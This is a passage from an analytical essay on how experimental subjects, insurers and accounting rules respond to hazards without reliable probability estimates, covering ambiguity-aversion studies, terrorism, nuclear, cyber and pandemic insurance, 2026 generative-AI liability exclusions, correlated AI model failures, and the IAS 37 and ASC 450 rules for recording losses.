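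Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, found even less aversion among 501 subjects, each of whom faced only one kind of bet. In the tasks with only gains or only losses, 63 to 78 percent of subjects made choices consistent with indifference to ambiguity. The fourfold pattern appeared only among the rest.

The task most like a rare hazard was a 10 percent chance of losing €20. Of the 25 people who clearly cared about ambiguity, 72 percent avoided the bag with unknown contents, as the pattern predicts. But 63 percent of all 73 people who faced this choice picked that bag, including about four in five of the other 48. Truly indifferent people might pick either bag, so many of those 48 may have mildly preferred unknown odds. This is weak support for the claim that people are especially averse to ambiguity about unlikely losses, which is the part of the pattern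 that matters most for catastrophes.

The largest comparison across countries, *Off the charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018), tested 2,939 students in 30 countries. Students in every country were averse to ambiguity about gains. They were much less averse to ambiguity about losses, and in both cases their choices responded only weakly to differences in likelihood. The study found little of the attraction to ambiguity that the fourfold pattern includes. Its best model explained only 3 percent of the variation between individuals.

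It is also unclear how well these measures predict what people do outside the laboratory. L'Haridon and colleagues cite a field experiment in India in which measured ambiguity aversion did not correlate with buying insurance. But in the Dutch sample, the types predicted who held risky investments, even after von Gaudecker and colleagues controlled for wealth and risk aversion. Repeated measurement may explain the better result, but findings about household investments are only weak evidence about how ministries set their budgets.

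### Paying nothing or far too much

A 10 percent chance is far higher than the annual probability of most catastrophes, and people behave differently when a loss is rarer. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had subjects bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1 to 90 percent. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1 percent, where the expected loss was 4 cents. At that probability the bids split into two groups, with some people bidding nothing and others bidding much more than 4 cents. A similar split appeared when the loss was $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds. McClelland and colleagues thought this matched evidence from real hazards, which people seem either to dismiss or to worry about too much.

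That experiment specified the probabilities, so missing numbers did not cause the split. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an insurance experiment with large stakes that compared exact and ambiguous versions of very small probabilities. Many people refused to pay anything in either case, but when the probability was ambiguous, fewer refused and the others were willing to pay more. Ambiguity therefore raised willingness to pay, as the fourfold pattern predicts for unlikely losses.

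*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation it discusses is that people ignore any probability below some threshold. Kunreuther and Pauly's *Neglecting Disaster* (2004) suggests that such a threshold could arise because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes money or effort, which may put people off insurance even when the premium is favorable. This is plausible for a homeowner wondering about floods, but less so for a government, which can easily afford to study a hazard that might cost it billions.

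The threshold also fits well with likelihood insensitivity. In the model that von Gaudecker and colleagues use, people give no weight to an event they consider impossible but substantial weight to any event they consider possible, however remote. Two officials who disagree only about whether a hazard is possible could therefore want very different budgets.

An agency that ignored every hazard with an annual probability below 1 percent might spend far too little, but it would treat recorded and unrecorded hazards alike, so it would not be neglecting unrecorded hazards relative to recorded ones. The insurance experiment with ambiguous probabilities found the opposite of neglect.

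### Policymakers at the Paris climate conference

Most of these subjects were students or members of the public. At the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris, Berger and Bosetti interviewed 80 volunteers from 49 countries. Of these, 43 were climate negotiators, including three heads of delegation, and most of the others came from advocacy groups, universities and companies. Each subject compared a counted urn, half red and half black, with Ellsberg's uncounted urn and two new ones:

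- **The coin-toss urn** held only red balls or only black ones, depending on the toss of a fair coin.
- **The experts' urn** had contents that nobody knew. One expert said that all the balls were red and another that all were black, and both had excellent track records.

Subjects chose a color and an urn to bet on, or said they did not mind which urn. A correct bet was worth €50, although only one respondent in 50 would play for real money. A Bayesian with no reason to favor either color would see an even chance of winning with any of the four urns. Only 18 percent of the policymakers treated all four alike.

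Of the 80 officials who volunteered, 57.5 percent preferred the counted urn, 15 percent preferred Ellsberg's and 27.5 percent were indifferent. Among 189 students at Bocconi University who made the same choices, 70.4 percent preferred the counted urn. The officials were thus somewhat less averse to ambiguity than the students, but with only 80 volunteers, the true share of such officials who prefer the counted urn could plausibly be from 47 to 68 percent.

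The experiment included the coin-toss urn to test whether ambiguity aversion is just a mistake in arithmetic. The urn is a *compound lottery*, a gamble whose outcome is another gamble. Earlier experiments had found that people who dislike compound lotteries also tend to dislike ambiguity. Perhaps both aversions arise because people fail to combine two stages of chance into one probability. If so, training might remove the aversion to ambiguity.

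The answers only partly support this idea. Of the 24 policymakers who avoided the coin-toss urn, 75 percent also avoided Ellsberg's, but so did 54 percent of the 41 who correctly treated the coin toss as an even chance. People's attitude to the experts' urn better predicted whether they avoided Ellsberg's. Of the 41 people who avoided the experts' urn, 83 percent also avoided Ellsberg's, compared with 30 percent of the 23 who were indifferent to the experts' urn. When Berger and Bosetti considered both attitudes together, only the attitude to the experts' urn still predicted whether someone was neutral about ambiguity.

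Policymakers who handled climate statistics well were more likely to see the coin-toss urn as an even chance, but about as likely as the rest to care about ambiguity. The same was true of people from richer countries. So better training in probability probably would not change how officials feel about a hazard on which experts disagree.

This finding is useful because officials often learn about hazards such as nuclear war through conflicting expert estimates. But every bet in Paris offered a gain at even odds, and aversion is common for such bets even among people who would react differently to an unlikely loss. The experiment shows that climate officials share an ordinary human attitude, but it doesn't show what they would spend on a catastrophic risk. Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that little evidence connects choices about urns with decisions elsewhere. They also note that officials'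 sense of competence may affect their decisions at work, since people can be more willing to bet on uncertain matters in fields they know well.

### Paying together to avert a shared loss

Several governments often share the job of preventing a catastrophe, and each would rather the others paid. In *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022) put a representative sample of 1,500 Spaniards in a similar position. Each member of a group of five had €5 in a safe that a thief might empty, and could privately give up some of the money to make the safe more secure. If the group's contributions reached a threshold, the chance of theft fell from 90 to 10 percent.

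In the baseline version, the threshold was either €5 or €10 with equal probability. A second version did not give the odds of the two thresholds. A third gave only limits on the chance of theft, which was at most 20 percent if the group paid enough and at least 80 percent if it did not. A fourth combined both kinds of ambiguity.

If people follow maxmin, which means planning for the worst case, ambiguity should make them give more. Suppose the other four members have given €8 in total. With known odds, another €2 raises the chance of keeping the remaining money from 50 to 90 percent. In the fourth version, someone following maxmin assumes that the threshold is €10 and that theft is certain if the group misses it, so the same €2 raises the chance from zero to 80 percent.

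Ambiguity made no detectable difference to how much people gave. The average was €2.72, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average change of more than about 30 cents in any version. People who were averse to ambiguity gave slightly less than others, the opposite of what maxmin implies.

*The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* offers two possible explanations. The first is that nobody in any version knew what the other members would do, so a little more uncertainty may not have mattered. The second is that people who care about their group may give enough to protect it whatever the odds. Groups gave €13.60 on average, well above even the higher threshold, so there was little room for ambiguity to raise giving further.

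*Risk and ambiguity in a public good game* (Van Driessche, Boun My and Brunette, 2024) also found no average effect of ambiguity, in an experiment with 192 students. In groups of four, each student divided 25 tokens between mitigation (self-protection), which made a climate disaster less likely for everyone, and adaptation (self-insurance), which reduced only their own loss. When the initial probability of disaster was known to be 83 percent, students put an average of 17.3 tokens into mitigation. When it might be 97, 83 or 70 percent, they put in 16.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because students had to spend every token, the experiment could not show whether ambiguity changes total spending.

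In the experiment, ambiguity-averse students did put less money into mitigation, as they might if they feared the highest of the three probabilities. In a version where students could buy information, those who learned that the danger was highest put 14.7 tokens into mitigation, compared with 20.2 for those who learned that it was lowest. Pessimistic students thus favored limiting their own losses over preventing the disaster, much as in Alary and colleagues' theory. But the ambiguity-averse students also mitigated less when they knew the probability, so they may just have been wary of relying on their partners.

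In other experiments, uncertainty harmed cooperation. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, found that groups always raised enough money when they knew exactly how much was needed. When they did not know the amount, contributions were more erratic and groups generally did worse, especially if they also did not know the odds of each possible amount. Van Driessche and colleagues also cite a 2008 experiment by Claudia Keser and Claude Montmarquette in which ambiguity reduced voluntary payments to make a common loss less likely.

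These results conflict partly because the baselines differed. A group that knows the exact threshold can agree on equal shares, and each member can see that holding back would ruin the plan. The Spanish groups lacked this advantage because even their baseline threshold was uncertain. But the difference in baselines can't explain why unknown odds did more harm than known odds in Dannenberg and colleagues' games but no harm in Spain. The Spanish groups may have found their task too easy for the effect to show.

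Where uncertainty did reduce contributions, it was probably because people could no longer rely on one another. This is a problem for countries trying to share the cost of preventing a pandemic, and Dannenberg and colleagues found that early and credible commitments help. But it is not a reason to expect a single agency with its own budget to underspend.

### From urns to budgets

Aversion to ambiguity does not predict underfunding, even for an institution that acts alone. In an urn experiment, subjects can easily tell which of two gambles has unknown odds. An official deciding whether to fund a precaution may see the unknown odds in either funding it or not funding it. If the hazard seems ambiguous and the precaution reliable, funding the precaution removes the ambiguity, so an official averse to ambiguity will want to fund it. If the precaution seems doubtful, the official sees a certain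 cost now and an uncertain benefit later. Brañas-Garza and colleagues describe the second case for climate policy, where a pessimist may fear spending heavily to cut emissions and then suffering much the same damage anyway.

The wording of a proposal could matter for the same reason. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programs, each of which would save 100 lives on the best estimate. One makes roads safer and has decades of data behind it, while the other makes a laboratory leak less likely and has almost none. If the wording makes an official think of the lives saved, the official may prefer the road program, as most people prefer the counted urn. If it makes the official think of the danger that will remain, the official may prefer the laboratory program, because the risk of a leak could be much worse than the estimate. Aversion to ambiguity could lead officials to neglect the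 laboratory risk in the first case and overreact to it in the second.

Laboratory subjects also have little reason to fear blame. L'Haridon and colleagues assured their students of anonymity because other research suggests that scrutiny may increase ambiguity aversion. Officials face close scrutiny, but it does not always make them more cautious. If a hazard has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, an official who pays for protection throughout a four-year term has a 96 percent chance of leaving office before anything happens. Critics can point to the cost every year, but if the official does not pay and the disaster happens, they will ask why nobody prepared. An official with a well-documented probability can defend either decision more easily than one who relies on a guess.

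A committee's budget for a hazard also depends on how it combines its members' preferences, especially if they are as divided as the bidders for insurance. Suppose six of ten members would pay nothing to avoid a remote loss and four would pay ten times the expected loss. The committee would probably spend nothing on the hazard if it took a majority vote, but four times the expected loss if it averaged the members' preferred budgets. An experiment that measured the members' attitudes perfectly would therefore not be enough to predict the budget.

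Finally, the money in most of these experiments belonged to the subjects, and the amounts were small. Someone who avoids the hidden box gives up, at most, a better chance of winning $15. An official spends taxpayers' money to prevent losses that will mostly fall on other people, perhaps after the official has retired. Experiments on actuaries and underwriters come closer to institutional practice, because the subjects are professionals who set prices for unlikely losses that their employers would have to pay.

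## How insurers price, exclude and return to hazards without loss data

Actuaries work out what an insurer should charge, and underwriters decide whether to accept the business. *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992) surveyed 469 North American actuaries about a hypothetical one-year warranty on a computer component that would cost $100 to repair. Some read that experts agreed on the probability of a breakdown. Others received the same number as a "best estimate" but were told that the experts disagreed and that they should not be at all confident in it. The survey also varied whether units would break down independently or share a manufacturing flaw, so that if one failed, all would.

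The average answers imply roughly these prices for each dollar of expected loss:

| | Agreed probability | Disputed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent breakdowns | $1.18 | $1.79 |
| One flaw in every unit | $1.67 | $2.78 |

Actuaries raised the price for a disputed probability by about half when breakdowns were independent and by two-thirds when they came from a shared flaw. Six actuaries refused to insure at all, five of them when the probability was disputed and the flaw was shared. The stakes and the best estimate were the same in both columns, so this is close to the comparison that defines neglect and overreaction, and the actuaries overreacted.

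The bottom row is harder to explain than the top. If all the units fail together or not at all, the insurer in effect holds one large bet. An actuary who averages the experts' estimates gets the same chance of losing that bet whether or not the experts agree, so expected utility theory predicts equal prices. Most actuaries who described their method started from the expected loss, and many then raised it by judgment. One added 25 percent as a "conf factor", presumably for confidence. Hogarth and Kunreuther separately consulted another actuary about a shared flaw. He was inclined to refuse coverage, or to charge nearly as much as the insurance would pay out, because he worried about ruin and about how directors, regulators and the trade press would react to a large loss.

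In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Kunreuther found that aversion to ambiguity faded as losses became more likely, and that people pricing insurance as sellers were more averse than those pricing it as buyers. Underwriters and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) also showed aversion in surveys. But all of these prices were hypothetical, and no competitor could undercut them.

### A 25 percent surcharge that may be arithmetic

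Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, put a similar question to 80 people at US insurance companies, most of them actuaries. Participants imagined insuring 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with a $100,000 claim for each badly damaged home. In the scenario, two modeling firms estimated the annual probability. They either agreed on 1 percent, both gave a range of 0.5 to 2 percent, or disagreed, with one confident that it was 0.5 percent and the other confident that it was 2 percent.

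For a one-year policy, average premiums were 25 percent higher with the shared range than with the agreed figure, and 30 percent higher with conflicting firms. These are geometric averages, which limit the effect of a few very high answers. Cabantous and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity aversion, but they chose the range so that its geometric mean was 1 percent, and its arithmetic mean is 1.25 percent. An insurer who gave the two ends equal weight would expect to pay $1,250 per home instead of $1,000, and could charge 25 percent more without being averse to ambiguity.

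Cabantous and colleagues saw this problem and made a second comparison, in which they subtracted the expected loss from each premium. The average margin was $632 with an agreed probability, $982 with a range and $948 with a conflict, and the differences were statistically significant. But they subtracted $1,125 from the ambiguous premiums instead of $1,250, which is 1.25 percent of $100,000. Correcting this lowers the two ambiguous margins to $857 and $823, still about $200 above $632. If insurers set their margin as a percentage of the expected loss, though, a $632 margin on an expected loss of $1,000 becomes $790 on $1,250, and the surcharge for ambiguity is only $67 or $33 on premiums of about $2,100.

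The median answers are better evidence of aversion. The median premium was $1,000 when the firms agreed, exactly the expected loss. It was $1,500 with a range and $1,925 with a conflict, both well above $1,250. The $1,925 premium is almost what an insurer would charge if it believed only the more pessimistic firm. So the typical respondent seems to have disliked ambiguity, although the headline figure of 25 to 30 percent does not establish this. The 1992 survey avoids the problem because it gave actuaries the same best estimate in every version.

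Whether insurers charged more for conflicting estimates than for a shared range depended on the hazard. When the two firms disagreed, one-year premiums averaged 8.5 percent higher for floods and 13.9 percent higher for hurricanes than when they gave the same range, but neither difference was statistically significant. For house fires, premiums were 8.3 percent lower when the firms disagreed, a difference that was just significant. Insurers have long records of fires, so they may have needed either firm's estimate less. When the firms disagreed about fire, 72 percent of respondents found the estimates unusual and 44 percent thought at least one firm had done poor work. For hurricanes, by contrast, about half found it unusual for two firms to agree on a precise number.

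### Why an insurer may be right to charge more

An insurer has more reason to care about disputed probabilities than a government with a much larger budget, because it must be able to pay its claims in a bad year. Suppose a company insures 1,000 homes for $100,000 each against fires that strike independently, and must have enough money to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200, the standard in Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers.

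If the annual probability is known to be 1.25 percent, the company needs enough money to pay 22 claims. Now suppose two equally credible estimates put the probability at 0.5 and 2 percent. The expected number of claims is still 12.5, but the company needs enough for 31, because if the higher estimate is right, 1.25 percent is too low for every house at once. Premiums of $1,250 per home bring in $1.25 million, so investors must supply $1.85 million instead of $0.95 million. If they want a 10 percent return, the disagreement adds $90 to the cost of each policy, or about 7 percent. This is a sound reason to charge more, but it can't explain the survey answers, because Cabantous and colleagues asked for premiums that excluded the cost of capital.

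Correlated losses raise premiums far more than disagreement about the probability does. If a single flood would destroy all 1,000 homes, the company needs $100 million to be sure of paying every claim. At the same return, that capital would cost nearly $9,900 per home, and the premium would have to be about nine times the expected loss. Few homeowners would pay that, even if everyone agreed on the probability.

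Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, model an insurer that must stay solvent under whichever credible model turns out to be correct. Its capital is

Z = min{x : max over π of P_π(loss > x) ≤ θ}

where each π is one model and θ is the highest acceptable chance of ruin, such as 0.5 percent. In the fire example, this rule requires money for 32 claims instead of 31. Its effect on a shared catastrophe can be enormous. If one model puts the chance of the flood at 0.4 percent and another at 0.6 percent, a company that averages them meets the 0.5 percent limit with no capital for the flood at all. A company that must satisfy both models needs the full $100 million. A solvency rule can thus ignore a remote catastrophe when the experts agree that it is remote, and make it uninsurable when one of them does not.

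Competition gives insurers another reason to add a surcharge. Customers buy from the cheapest insurer, which is often the one that has most underestimated the hazard, a problem economists call the *winner's curse*. The harder the probability is to estimate, the more an insurer should allow for the possibility that it won the business because its estimate was too low. Managers may also be more cautious than shareholders would like, since they can lose their jobs if the insurer becomes insolvent.

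Insurers therefore charge high prices for disputed hazards partly as a reasonable response to limited capital and partly because they dislike the unknown. Neither reason leads them to treat an unknown risk as zero, but they have often done so when a policy covered a hazard that nobody had thought to price.

### Terrorism before and after September 2001

Before September 2001, most US commercial property policies covered terrorism without mentioning it, a practice known as *silent cover*. The policies covered any cause of loss they did not exclude, and insurers seldom excluded terrorism or charged separately for it, even after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

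The attacks of September 11 cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers bore most of that cost and then largely stopped covering terrorism. By early 2002, regulators in 45 states had allowed insurers to add a terrorism *exclusion*, a clause that removes a named cause of loss from a policy's coverage.

Some customers could still buy cover, but at much higher prices. Before the attacks, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism insurance. Afterward, insurers offered it only $150 million of cover, for $6.9 million a year. The annual price per million dollars of cover rose from $167 to $46,000. If any attack would use up the whole policy, the old premiums would cover one attack every 6,000 years, and the new premiums one every 22 years.

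The danger to the airport had no agreed probability before or after the attacks, but any careful estimate of it is unlikely to have risen 276-fold. Some of the price increase reflected scarcity, because the attacks had used up capital that insurers needed to back new policies. But the old price looks like neglect, since terrorists had already attacked a major US building, and the new one may have been an overreaction.

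Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002. It canceled existing terrorism exclusions and required insurers to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as for other losses, although customers could decline it. In return, the federal government promised to pay 90 percent of an insurer's losses from a qualifying attack above a deductible, up to an annual total of $100 billion for the industry and government together. Such a public promise to pay insured losses above a set level is called a *government backstop*. According to the broker Marsh, 27 percent of its large US clients bought terrorism cover in 2003 and nearly 60 percent did in 2005.

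The act limited how much an insurer could lose, but it didn't make the likelihood of an attack any clearer. Two months after it passed, Doherty and Kleindorfer (2003) wrote in *Ambiguity and the Insurance of Catastrophic Losses* that insurers were setting premiums with only a vague idea of their expected losses. The paper described terrorism as a game against an intelligent and malicious opponent, which called for new modeling methods as well as more data. Since the act also obliged insurers to offer cover, the market's recovery doesn't prove that they would have returned willingly at that level of risk. But it does suggest that insurers can do business without a probability if somebody else takes the extreme losses.

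The government charges no premium in advance for this protection, although it can recover some of its payments afterwards through a surcharge on policyholders. Policyholders therefore pay less than the full expected cost, and the owner of a likely target has less reason to spend money making it safer. The program paid no claims in its first two decades.

### Nuclear accidents, cyberattacks and pandemics

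The federal government backed insurance for nuclear power before any disaster had occurred. In the 1950s, private insurers could raise only $60 million of liability cover for a reactor, and electricity companies would not build reactors with so little cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of federal protection and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. Insurers excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary property policies, and they still do.

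Congress later replaced most of the federal money with a promise by reactor owners to pay for one another's accidents. If the damage exceeds a plant's own insurance, every owner owes more than $150 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Doherty and Kleindorfer explain that such an arrangement suits a hazard whose probability cannot be estimated, because an insurer that doesn't know the expected loss cannot calculate a premium in advance but can still divide the actual loss afterward. In their model, companies unharmed by the catastrophe pay extra to help those it hits, and the parties can gain purely because they dislike ambiguity.

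Some of the losses from cyberattacks fell on insurers who had never meant to cover them. In 2017, the NotPetya malware, which the US government blamed on Russia, spread worldwide and disabled computers at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023. By then, insurers had begun to remove cyber losses from ordinary policies and sell separate cover for them. In 2023, the Lloyd's of London market began requiring its cyber insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. Specialist insurers were again covering ordinary cyberattacks, but not catastrophic ones. The US Treasury had asked for comments in 2022 on whether the federal government should backstop catastrophic cyber losses.

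After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the US insurance industry's standard-forms body wrote an exclusion for losses caused by viruses, and many insurers had adopted it by the time of COVID-19. Most businesses that sued over income lost in 2020 were unsuccessful, partly because courts held that a closure was not physical damage. Customers, too, can fail to act on a hazard without a recent loss. A specialist pandemic policy that Marsh and the reinsurer Munich Re launched in 2018 found hardly any buyers before COVID-19. The organizers of the Wimbledon tennis tournament were an exception. They had reportedly paid around $2 million a year for pandemic cover since SARS, and collected about $140 million. A bill to create a US government backstop for pandemic insurance did not pass in 2020.

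### What hurricane models changed after 1992

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992. It cost insurers about $15 billion, and around a dozen of them failed. Insurers had mostly based hurricane premiums on their own plentiful claims data from recent decades. That data understated the risk because few severe storms had hit the state in those decades and far fewer people had lived on its coast.

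A few firms were already building an alternative, the *catastrophe model*, which estimates losses that have never occurred by combining things people can measure separately:

1. Meteorological records show how often storms form, where they travel and how strong they become. From these, the model generates thousands of years of artificial storms.
2. For each storm, it calculates the wind speed at every insured address.
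3. Engineering studies and past claims show how much damage a given wind does to each type of building.
4. The model applies the terms of the policies and adds up the claims, which gives the probability of exceeding any chosen loss.

Within hours of Andrew's landfall, one of these firms, Applied Insurance Research, estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, far more than most insurers expected. Doherty and Kleindorfer credit the models that followed Andrew and the 1994 Northridge earthquake with vastly improving estimates of hurricane and earthquake risk. Insurers could now see that too many of their customers lived on the same stretch of coast, and could work out what to charge each of them.

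The models did not restore the old market. Insurers raised prices and tried to drop coastal customers, and in 1993 Florida created a public reinsurance fund. Even with better probability estimates, one hurricane can still hit thousands of insured houses on the same day. The models also give different estimates because records of the most intense storms are short and, as Walker and Dietz note, scientists disagree about how hurricanes form and how climate change will affect them. After the severe seasons of 2004 and 2005, some modeling firms revised their estimates again.

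Hurricanes thus help to separate the two obstacles to insurance. Modeling did much to supply the missing probability estimates, and public money was still needed largely because hurricanes cause many losses at once.

### AI exclusions in 2026

Until recently, insurers covered AI much as they had once covered terrorism, by not excluding it. An ordinary liability policy might pay if a chatbot defamed someone or a faulty design tool led to an injury. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" to the silent cyber cover of twenty years ago, and expects AI exclusions to spread faster than cyber exclusions did.

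The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most US insurers build on. In January 2026, it made three optional exclusions available for general liability policies, which businesses buy against claims that they have injured someone or damaged property. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. The second applies only to advertising and similar personal injuries such as defamation, and the third to harm from products and finished work. The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* describes this exclusion as applying to any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, a much wider category than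 generative AI.

Insurers have filed these clauses quickly. By April, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway, AIG and Berkley had all applied to use the standard forms or their own versions, according to Rosanes (2026) in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. State regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to figures from The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, made the fullest count. It found that state records of generative AI exclusions rose from none in mid-2025 to 4,078 by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

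These filing records do not show how many customers have lost cover. An insurer that files one clause in forty states presumably adds forty records, even if no policy changes. *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, said in a Claims Journal interview, republished by Carrier Management, that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The spread of filings shows that insurers want the freedom to refuse AI losses, but not that they have generally done so.

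The clauses also exclude losses unlike those insurers say they fear. Under the broadest form, a contractor who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim to which that estimate contributed. Liability insurers have decades of experience with such claims, and a mistake in one estimate does not make thousands of others more likely. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that without them underwriters might decline to insure a customer at all. This is plausible for a company whose main product is an AI system, but much less so for a builder who occasionally uses a chatbot.

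### Specialist policies

Other insurers have begun to sell the cover that these clauses remove. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling a policy through Lloyd's that pays for certain losses if an AI tool performs worse than it did when first assessed. These insurers can create the data they lack by testing a system before they cover it. If a chatbot gives wrong answers 5 percent of the time in a trial, an underwriter can use that rate to help set a premium.

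Lawsuits also provide data. Testudo, an insurer that specializes in AI, tracks US cases about generative AI. A study by the broker Gallagher drew on its records and found that AI-related lawsuits increased almost elevenfold from 2021 to 2025, according to Carrier Management. Patents, copyright and personal injuries such as privacy violations each accounted for about a tenth of the cases, so the early record is varied. It can help insurers price copyright claims, but it includes no catastrophes that they could use to estimate the risk of future ones.

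The new market is still small and uneven. When insurers began to exclude cyber losses from general policies, customers could already buy separate cyber cover. For generative AI, Trades Coverage found no *admitted* replacement cover in 2026, meaning cover from a licensed insurer that has filed its terms with the state. Demand may be a problem too. *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026) reports that Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance wholesaler CRC Specialty, thinks businesses recognize the exposure but may not pay for cover until there are real losses. Pandemic insurance had the same problem before 2020.

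### One faulty model, many clients

AI losses are hardest to insure when a single flaw causes them in many places. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective products before anyone notices, so the insurer receives thousands of identical claims where it expected one. The same could happen across companies that rely on the same underlying model.

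Suppose 10,000 businesses use one model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, their insurer expects ten claims a year, or $10 million, and will have at most 19 claims in 199 years out of 200. If instead a single flaw would cause all the failures, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer will pay nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the remaining year.

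After twenty years, there would be a 98 percent chance that the insurer had never paid a claim, so its records would show a very profitable business and little sign of the risk. A solvency rule that considers only the worst year in 200 would require no capital for the flaw. Real failures would fall somewhere between the two extremes, since companies use the same model for different tasks and check its work with varying care. Nobody knows where, so insurers don't know the correlation between losses or their probability.

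The usual remedies are weak here. Reinsurance spreads the losses from a flood in one region across companies elsewhere, but businesses in every region may use the same few models. Doherty and Kleindorfer's plan to charge the survivors after a disaster works only if there are enough survivors. An insurer could limit how many of its customers depend on any one model, but it would have to know which models they use, including those inside software they buy.

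Developers would struggle to cover such a loss too. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Companies list unlikely dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that Anthropic considers such an incident probable.

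*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures for building a robust US market for AI insurance. The history of other hazards suggests two kinds of public help. A database of AI incidents would help insurers price common failures, and a government backstop would limit their losses from a failure that affects many policyholders at once. The nuclear scheme would be hard to copy, though, because it spreads the cost of one accident over the owners of more than ninety reactors. Only a handful of companies build the leading AI models, and the one at fault might be among the few able to pay.

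### Whether an exclusion is neglect

An insurer treats the hazard of AI as zero when it covers AI losses without charging for them. If it later excludes those losses, it presumably thinks they might cost more than customers would pay to insure them. As a judgment about the insurer's own money, the exclusion is closer to overreaction than to neglect, particularly for small and familiar claims. Excluding losses from a flaw shared by thousands of customers may be prudent.

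An exclusion passes the loss to the customers and to the people they harm, who may not be able to recover anything from a bankrupt company. Whether anyone then neglects the hazard depends on what the customers do. In 2002, building owners and lenders knew that they had lost terrorism cover, and they lobbied Congress until it acted. An AI exclusion is easier to miss. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, tells insurance brokers that most of their clients have not checked whether they are covered. A business that does not know about the exclusion will spend no more on safety than it did when its policy didn't mention AI, and will be worse off if something goes wrong.

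An insurer that excludes a risk also loses some of its influence over safety. Fire insurers have long inspected buildings and charged less for those with sprinklers. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should likewise require good risk management for full cover instead of excluding AI. This could reduce ordinary failures, because an insurer can check whether a customer tests its systems and has people review their output. It would do less about flaws in the underlying model, which the customer usually can't see or repair. To address those, the insurer would have to impose conditions on the developer, which it can't do through a contractor's general liability policy.

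## How accounts, budgets and risk registers treat losses nobody can estimate

A business that loses its insurance against a hazard has to bear any loss itself. The hazard may still not appear in its accounts, because accounting rules determine which possible losses a company records. Governments follow similar rules when they draw up budgets and lists of national risks. All these rules can leave out a hazard even if everyone who applies them thinks it is serious.

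### Which losses a company records

Most large companies outside the United States follow standards from the International Accounting Standards Board. Under one of these, *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, a company records an uncertain payment as a liability, called a *provision*, only if it meets three conditions. A past event must have created an obligation, the company must be more likely than not to have to pay, and it must be able to estimate the amount reliably. Otherwise it records no liability, but it generally has to describe the possible loss in a note unless the chance of paying is remote.

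Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 machines under warranty, and each has a 1 percent chance of needing a $100,000 repair. The company is also defending a lawsuit over a past accident, and its lawyers estimate a 10 percent chance that it will have to pay $100 million. The expected loss is $10 million in both cases. Companies must judge a large group of similar obligations as a whole, and some of the machines are almost certain to fail. The manufacturer therefore records $10 million for the warranties, but it records nothing for the lawsuit because it will probably win.

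Both probabilities in this example are known. The rule works against rare, one-off losses whether or not anyone can estimate them. A missing estimate of the amount should seldom matter, because the IASB expects companies to be able to make an adequate one "except in extremely rare cases".

Being unable to estimate a loss can matter more under ASC 450, the American standard. A company must record a loss if it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* notes that the standard puts no number on "probable", but accountants generally take it to mean well above 50 percent. According to The Tax Adviser, a company that cannot estimate the amount cannot record any loss, and can only disclose the problem and explain why it has no estimate. A company that is 90 percent sure of a loss of unknown size therefore shows no liability for it on its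 balance sheet, the same as a company that expects no loss.

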